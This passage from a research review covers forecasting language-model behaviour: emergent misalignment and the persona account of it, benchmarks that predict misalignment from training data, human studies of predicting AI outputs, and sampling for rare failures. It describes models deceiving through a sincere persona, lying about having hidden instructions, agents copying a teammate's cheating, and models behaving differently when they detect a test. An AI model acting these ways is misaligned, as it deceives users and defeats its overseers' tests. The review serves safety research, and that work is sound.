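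Marks and colleagues also describe how a model could deceive users even if none of the characters it writes is deceptive. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to write a character who lies, or it might learn to switch, whenever the subject comes up, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. The second character would be sincere, so someone who tested only that character's honesty would find nothing wrong.

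### Predictions recorded in advance

Marks and colleagues published their rule after researchers had found emergent misalignment, the bird-name effect and the benefit of requesting the insecure code. The rule accounts for all three results, but many other rules could too, so predicting new results in advance is a harder test.

*On Emergent Misalignment* contains two predictions from early 2025. For one, its author asked Claude 3.7, which gave an 85% chance that a base model, which has had only pretraining, would also show emergent misalignment. This was a useful test because some commentators suspected that training on insecure code merely reversed what the model had learned in post-training, and a base model would have nothing to reverse. Betley and colleagues later trained a base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and found the effect. They had to put each question inside the code of a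 web application because the model answered everything with code. A referee objected that this format was too close to the training data for the result to count. However, some of the answers encouraged users to hurt themselves, which has nothing to do with insecure code.

The other forecast came from a commentator called Janus, who expected the effects to be greater in stronger models of the same general type. Betley and colleagues had already seen less misalignment in weaker models, but GPT-4.1 later showed more of it than GPT-4o, as Janus had predicted. Turner and colleagues found that the rate of misalignment rose with model size in two of the three model families they tested. Evans suggests that a model must understand why secretly insecure code is bad before it can draw conclusions about the character who writes it.

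Two correct forecasts are encouraging but weak evidence, because they were selected from a much larger discussion and neither came from applying the rule step by step. The blog post's author also expects the effect to shrink eventually, as models become precise enough to learn that only the code should be bad. The results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 can't show whether this will happen, because both models are now old.

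Marks and colleagues make some predictions that others could test. For example, a developer who wants a model to keep its instructions secret could train it to reply either that it doesn't know of any instructions or that it can't reveal them. Both replies keep the secret, but the first is a lie, so Marks and colleagues predict that training on it will make the assistant more willing to lie elsewhere. They report no experiment on this. To test it well, researchers would state beforehand how much more lying they expect, and on which questions.

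In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) predicted how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking would fail in real use by simulating that use, without relying on a theory of its character. They registered numerical forecasts and scoring rules on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later found two errors, one of which was that they had registered an earlier model's rate of invented facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Readers can see such corrections because the original figures were registered, but they have no record to check when someone calls a result obvious only afterwards.

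### Forecasting from the training data

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far of forecasts about training. It has more than 5,000 questions, each combining one of 17 models, one of 32 training datasets and one of 16 kinds of failure, such as deception or flattery. For example, a forecaster might have to predict whether GPT-4.1 will become more deceptive after training on business advice that flatters users who have bad plans. The forecaster sees the training data and a description of the model, then gives a probability.

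The researchers fine-tuned the model and compared its behavior before and after. For each kind of failure, they used 200 multiple-choice questions with one misaligned option and asked each question 20 times. They counted a failure as emerging only if the model chose the misaligned option more often after training, and the increase was both statistically detectable and larger than the model's usual change after harmless training. They tested forecasters on 426 cases with stronger models and new data. Failures emerged in 95 of them, or 22%.

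| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model about to be trained | 0.45 |
| 17 leading AI models, prompted directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| How often each kind of failure emerged in earlier training | 0.71 |
| Three leading models, also shown how weaker models changed | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 0.80 |

The AI models that received only a prompt were not much better than guessing, and ranked the cases less well than a list of how common each failure had been. Chen and colleagues' own method has an AI auditor examine the data and write a short report. A second AI reads the report and scores how coherently the data push toward each kind of failure, as a trait that a model would adopt and not as scattered mistakes. The highest of these scores serves as a measure of how broadly the data push toward misbehavior. A formula then combines four numbers:

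$$\operatorname{logit}p=-1.97+0.96\,\alpha+2.40\,B-0.50\,\gamma-0.19\,b$$

Here $\alpha$ is how often this kind of failure emerged in earlier training, $B$ is the broad score, $\gamma$ is the score for this particular failure, and $b$ is how often the model chose the misaligned option before training. Each is measured in standard deviations from its average. The forecast is 12% when all four are average. It rises to 48% when $B$ and $\gamma$ are both one standard deviation above average, and falls to 2% when both are one below. The method's Brier score was 0.134, compared with about 0.17 for always forecasting 22%.

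A large part of this success comes from knowing which failures are common. The method reached an AUROC of 0.74 without reading the data. But a developer choosing between two datasets wants to know which is more likely to cause a particular failure, such as deception, and knowing how common deception is overall doesn't help with that choice. When the researchers compared only cases with the same kind of failure, the earlier frequency alone scored exactly 0.50, which is chance level. Adding the model's behavior before training raised this to 0.70, and reading the data raised it to about 0.80.

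The benchmark compared AI systems with formulas, not with human forecasters, so it does not measure how well people forecast. The prompts gave the AI forecasters definitions, sample questions and training examples, but did not ask them to imagine what sort of character would write the replies. Their poor results therefore don't test the rule that Marks and colleagues propose or show that this kind of reasoning fails. The task was also hard because the researchers had filtered the harmful data so that an AI safety monitor would not flag it.

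The successful method borrows something from character-based reasoning. Chen and colleagues chose a broad score because they thought emergent misalignment comes from a generally bad character rather than from the topic of the training data. The broad score correlated with the number of different failures that emerged (0.79). This fits the idea that bad training changes a whole character but does not clearly support it, because the broad score and the score for a particular failure were almost identical in practice, and leaving out either one did not make the forecasts worse. The second AI also rated each dataset for "persona", but the method did not use that rating.

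The method's forecasts also depend much more on the data than on the model. For a given dataset and kind of failure, forecasts for two models could differ only if the models behaved differently before training, and that behavior had a small and uncertain effect. The test of latent beliefs, by contrast, inferred a separate number from each model's own answers. The outcomes were also limited to multiple-choice answers after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, so the scores may not carry over to long conversations or to training by trial and reward. When the researchers used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from real training data, models usually gave fewer misaligned answers on the multiple-choice test, but a test with open-ended conversations showed no clear improvement over leaving the data unfiltered.

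## What makes people's predictions better

Frequent use of AI did not make people better at predicting GPT-4o's choices, and reading a model's explanations raised accuracy by only about two percentage points in Hong and Roth's experiment. Other approaches have worked better, though researchers have mostly tested them on systems simpler than current chatbots. People can look for one idea that summarizes what a system does, practice with feedback, or learn where the system tends to fail. Instead of using psychology, they can run the model on similar cases and count its responses.

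### When a complex system is easy to predict

A system can be complicated inside and still easy to predict. For example, if a developer uses a language model to sort posts into political and non-political ones, most people can guess where it will put a given post without knowing anything about the model's weights. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people can predict an algorithm if and only if it meets three conditions.

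| Condition | Meaning | A feed that meets it | A feed that fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | The idea behind the algorithm comes easily to mind | Most likes first | Highest share of commas first |
| Compact | People can hold it in mind as a single idea | Newest first | Best or worst writing first, depending on a post's likes |
| Aligned | People who apply the idea get the same result as the algorithm | Most likes first | Most likes first, with random errors added |

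To test this, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people in the US to one of 25 algorithms for ordering a social media feed. Participants saw political posts from Twitter/X, with the posts the algorithm ranked highest at the top and posts it ranked very low at the bottom. They weren't told how the algorithm worked. They practiced predicting which of two new posts it would rank higher, and learned each time whether they were right. Then they made more predictions without feedback.

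Participants predicted correctly 85% of the time for the five algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% of the time for the other 20. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was at least 79.6% for each of the five and at most 61.6% for each of the 20. Meeting only one or two conditions made no detectable difference.

Part of this result is true almost by definition. If people apply an idea and get different answers from the algorithm, the idea can't help them predict it. It is more informative that computational complexity mattered so little. People were bad at predicting an algorithm that only counted words like "I" and "my", but good at predicting one that used GPT-4o to rate the quality of the writing. However, the researchers themselves decided which algorithms met which conditions, and some of those that failed were quite contrived.

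Few of these algorithms resemble a chatbot. Most count likes or words, use smaller text classifiers, or combine several such scores. GPT-4o supplied the ratings for two of the five predictable ones, but its only job was to score each post from 0 to 1 for writing quality or for how factual it sounded. The results suggest that people can predict a language model well when it does a single familiar task. They are much weaker evidence that people can predict a chatbot that answers any request and whose behavior depends on the conversation.

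Folk psychology mostly provides short, readily available ideas, such as "it is good at math", but what people expect from these ideas often doesn't match the model's behavior. People expect a model that is good at math to solve nearly all easy problems, but ChatGPT missed about a fifth of them in Dreyfuss and Raux's data.

### Finding the right idea and applying it

Participants also described how they thought their algorithm worked, and the researchers rated how well each description matched the actual algorithm. Participants whose descriptions were a full match predicted 97.5% of the rankings correctly, compared with 90% for a close match and 55% for a completely wrong description. Participants who had the right idea could therefore apply it easily, but only 133 of the 1,250 had found it or come close.

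Popowski and colleagues report that 61% of participants had a full or close match when the algorithm met all three conditions, and fewer than 1% had one when it didn't. The 61% seems too high, because they also report that this was 125 people, and the group should have been about 250. The share would then be about 50%, which is still far above 1%.

Finding the right idea was harder partly because people started with the most familiar ones. Among participants whose algorithm ignored likes, replies and other signs of engagement, 44% still thought it used them. Others added a new factor each time a practice answer proved them wrong, without working out how the factors combined. Such a theory is hard to disprove because some combination of factors will fit almost any result, but it gives no definite prediction. Errors in the algorithm could also make people abandon a good idea. One participant's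 algorithm put factual posts first, but with errors added. The participant first thought it separated news from opinion, but ended with "no idea".

Applying an idea may usually be harder than the 97.5% figure suggests. The ideas people found were mostly simple, like counting likes, and each pair contained posts that the algorithm ranked very differently. Someone who correctly thinks a chatbot aims to be helpful still has to work out what it will treat as helpful in a particular case.

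About 8% of participants scored 80% or more on their predictions even though their description had little or nothing in common with the algorithm. A wrong description could still work because, for instance, posts with many likes also had many retweets, so ranking by either gave the same order. Two people whose algorithm counted first-person pronouns got nearly everything right by ranking posts from 15 to 17 days old lower. Their rule would probably have failed on a new set of posts. Similarly, a user with a wrong idea of a chatbot may predict its responses to familiar requests but not to new ones.

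### Taking the model's perspective

People who are good at working out what others know and intend, an ability psychologists call theory of mind, tend to make better teammates. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) looked for the same effect when people work with AI. They analyzed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions on math, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy rose by an average of 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama.

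Language models scored each user's prompts for signs of perspective taking, such as tailoring a request to what the AI knows and can do. Users with higher scores did better when working with the AI, but not clearly better when working alone. After accounting for solo ability, the correlation between these scores and skill at working with AI was 0.22. The AI's replies were also better on questions where users showed more perspective taking than they usually did.

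These results measure how well people and AI performed together. Users didn't have to predict what GPT-4o or Llama would answer, so they could score well without being able to. Riedl and Weidmann also point out that a clear, well-specified prompt may get a better reply whether or not its writer was thinking about what the AI knows. They controlled for prompt length and readability, but the study is observational, so it can't show that perspective taking caused the improvement.

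### Practice with feedback

In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 participants predicted whether an AI had correctly identified the most common color in an animation of colored dots. In each of 50 rounds, they watched the animation, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, made their prediction, and then learned whether it was correct. Each color had the same number of dots, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue.

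| The AI's stated confidence | Accuracy in rounds 1–10 | Accuracy in rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People quickly learned to correct for an AI that was too confident or not confident enough. They found it much harder to correct for one that was more confident when it was wrong, and 44% of the group given that AI never got reliably above chance. That group had started by assuming that a confident adviser is more likely to be right, which is sensible with people.

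The AI was simulated, and its confidence was far more informative than a real model's. An ideal observer could have predicted 97% of the outcomes, which corresponds to an AUROC close to 1. Steyvers and colleagues had earlier tested language models whose internal confidence had an AUROC of about 0.75. Practice with a real chatbot would probably help less, and users often don't find out whether an answer was right.

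Even with feedback after every answer, people may change their expectations too little. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju had 240 people work with a scripted AI that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. After each of ten rounds per task, participants stated the chance that its next answer would be correct. The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule. If someone starts with an estimate $p_0$ and gives it as much weight as $S$ past answers, then after $c$ correct and $f$ incorrect answers the estimate should be

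$$\frac{S\,p_0+c}{S+c+f}$$

Suppose a participant starts with an estimate of 70%, given as much weight as 10 answers, and the AI then gets three of ten grammar questions right. The estimate should fall to (7 + 3)/20, or 50%. Participants moved only about half as far as the rule required, which would leave this estimate at 60%, twice the AI's actual rate of 30%. They also carried expectations from one task to the next. An estimate 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting estimate 3 to 4 points higher in the next, although the AI's accuracy on the two tasks was unrelated.

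In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), the same researchers found that 67% of the estimates did not change after feedback. When people did change an estimate, they moved it about as far as Bayes' rule required. Some people may have learned too little to report a change, or rounded their answers, so the unchanged estimates don't show that they ignored the feedback.

Telling people how accurate an AI is also helps only partly. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants who received an AI's accuracy rates later estimated those rates more accurately than other participants did, but still not accurately enough. The information barely changed how they used the AI's recommendations.

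### Teaching people where a model fails

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) taught 20 people about the strengths and weaknesses of GPT-3.5-turbo. Before and after the lesson, participants decided whether they would use the model for each of 20 test questions. This measured whether they could anticipate its errors, even on questions they couldn't answer themselves. Eighteen of the 20 participants improved, and the average effect was large (0.88 standard deviations).

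The gains varied a lot by subject. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts and from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Participants seem to have applied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses to questions where those descriptions didn't apply. The study was also small, and its participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends. They saw the same questions twice, and the researchers describe no comparison group that went untaught, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

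As models improve, there may be fewer patterns in their errors to teach people. Stringham and colleagues looked for kinds of school math problem that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. They found five for GPT-3.5-turbo, which accounted for 38% of its errors, and one for GPT-4o, which accounted for 11%. If the remaining errors are scattered over many kinds of problem, people can't avoid them by remembering a few rules, and any rules they learn may be wrong for the next release.

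Teaching people how models work in general might also improve their predictions. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who played the part of a model in training rated their own AI literacy higher than a control group did, though that doesn't necessarily mean they would predict better. Changing how a system is presented can help too. When Dreyfuss and Raux called their AI a "black box", more people made the best choice about when to use it.

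In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) had 246 people rate six traits of Llama 3.1 8B, such as empathy and sycophancy, before and after a ten-minute conversation with it. Some participants saw a chart of these traits, calculated from the model's internal activity. They made smaller errors than those who saw no chart, and a chart that changed during the conversation helped more than a fixed one. But the researchers measured errors against the same internal scores that the chart displayed, and participants could see the chart while making their predictions. The improvement therefore partly reflects how well they read the chart, and doesn't show that they would better predict the model's next reply.

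### Counting how often the model fails

Sampling a model means running it on similar cases and using the observed failure rate as the forecast. People can do this without working out what causes the failures, which was the hardest step for participants in Popowski and colleagues' experiment.

It can take many runs, though. Suppose a model fails on 5% of a certain kind of request. Someone who tries 20 requests has a 36% chance of seeing no failures at all, and needs 59 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. To estimate the rate within a margin $m$, with 95% confidence, the number of runs needed is about

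$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

When $p$ = 0.05, estimating it with a margin of 2 percentage points takes 3.84 × 0.0475/0.0004, or about 460 runs. A margin of 1 point takes about 1,800. A developer can automate these runs, but few users will.

The runs also have to cover the right cases. Repeating one prompt 460 times measures the failure rate for that prompt only. If the tester uses 460 different prompts instead, the result is an average over whatever mixture they came from. The tester has to decide which cases count as similar, which requires some idea of what affects the model. GPT-4's success at a sum could depend on how the user typed it, and a tester who grouped every version together as addition would miss the difference.

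Folk psychology can still help when there are only a few samples, because it gives the user a starting estimate to update. A user might expect a model to fail 20% of the time and give this expectation the weight of 10 runs. After seeing 2 failures in 40 runs, the user should estimate a failure rate of (2 + 2)/(10 + 40), or 8%. After 20 failures in 400 runs, the original expectation would hardly matter, and the estimate would be 5.4%, close to the observed rate of 5%.

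None of these experiments compared people's folk-psychological forecasts with sampling on the same cases. The nearest comparison is Chen and colleagues' test of forecasts about training, which used AI forecasters rather than people. In that test, past failure rates did better than leading AI models that received only a prompt.

### Where sampling falls short

Rare failures can escape even a large test. If a model gives dangerous instructions once in 100,000 requests, a test of 1,000 requests has a 1% chance of finding this, but it is almost certain to happen within a million requests from users. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast such failures from smaller tests. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability $p$ of the unwanted output, even if the model has never produced it. They then look at how the highest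 of these probabilities grows as the number of prompts increases. The growth is roughly regular on the scale

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

where each tenfold increase in prompts adds about the same amount to $\psi$. These invented numbers show how a forecast works:

| Number of prompts | $\psi$ | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% (measured) |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% (forecast) |
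| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% (forecast) |

The researchers tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using older Claude models. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Such forecasts are useful as warnings, but even when one is that accurate, a forecast of 1% could mean a true value anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.

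Jones and colleagues assume that later prompts come from the same mixture as the test prompts. If people start using a model in a new way, the measured rate may no longer apply. For example, no number of extra runs with a single agent would have shown how often Vaid's agents cheated after seeing a teammate cheat. Folk psychology might have suggested testing this, since people also copy colleagues who get away with cheating.

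Sampling can also mislead if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. More runs would not correct this error, because they would only measure the model's behavior in tests more precisely. Testers can reduce the risk by using realistic conversations, as OpenAI's researchers did when they simulated the use of GPT-5.4 Thinking before its release, but they still have to check the forecast against the model's behavior after release.
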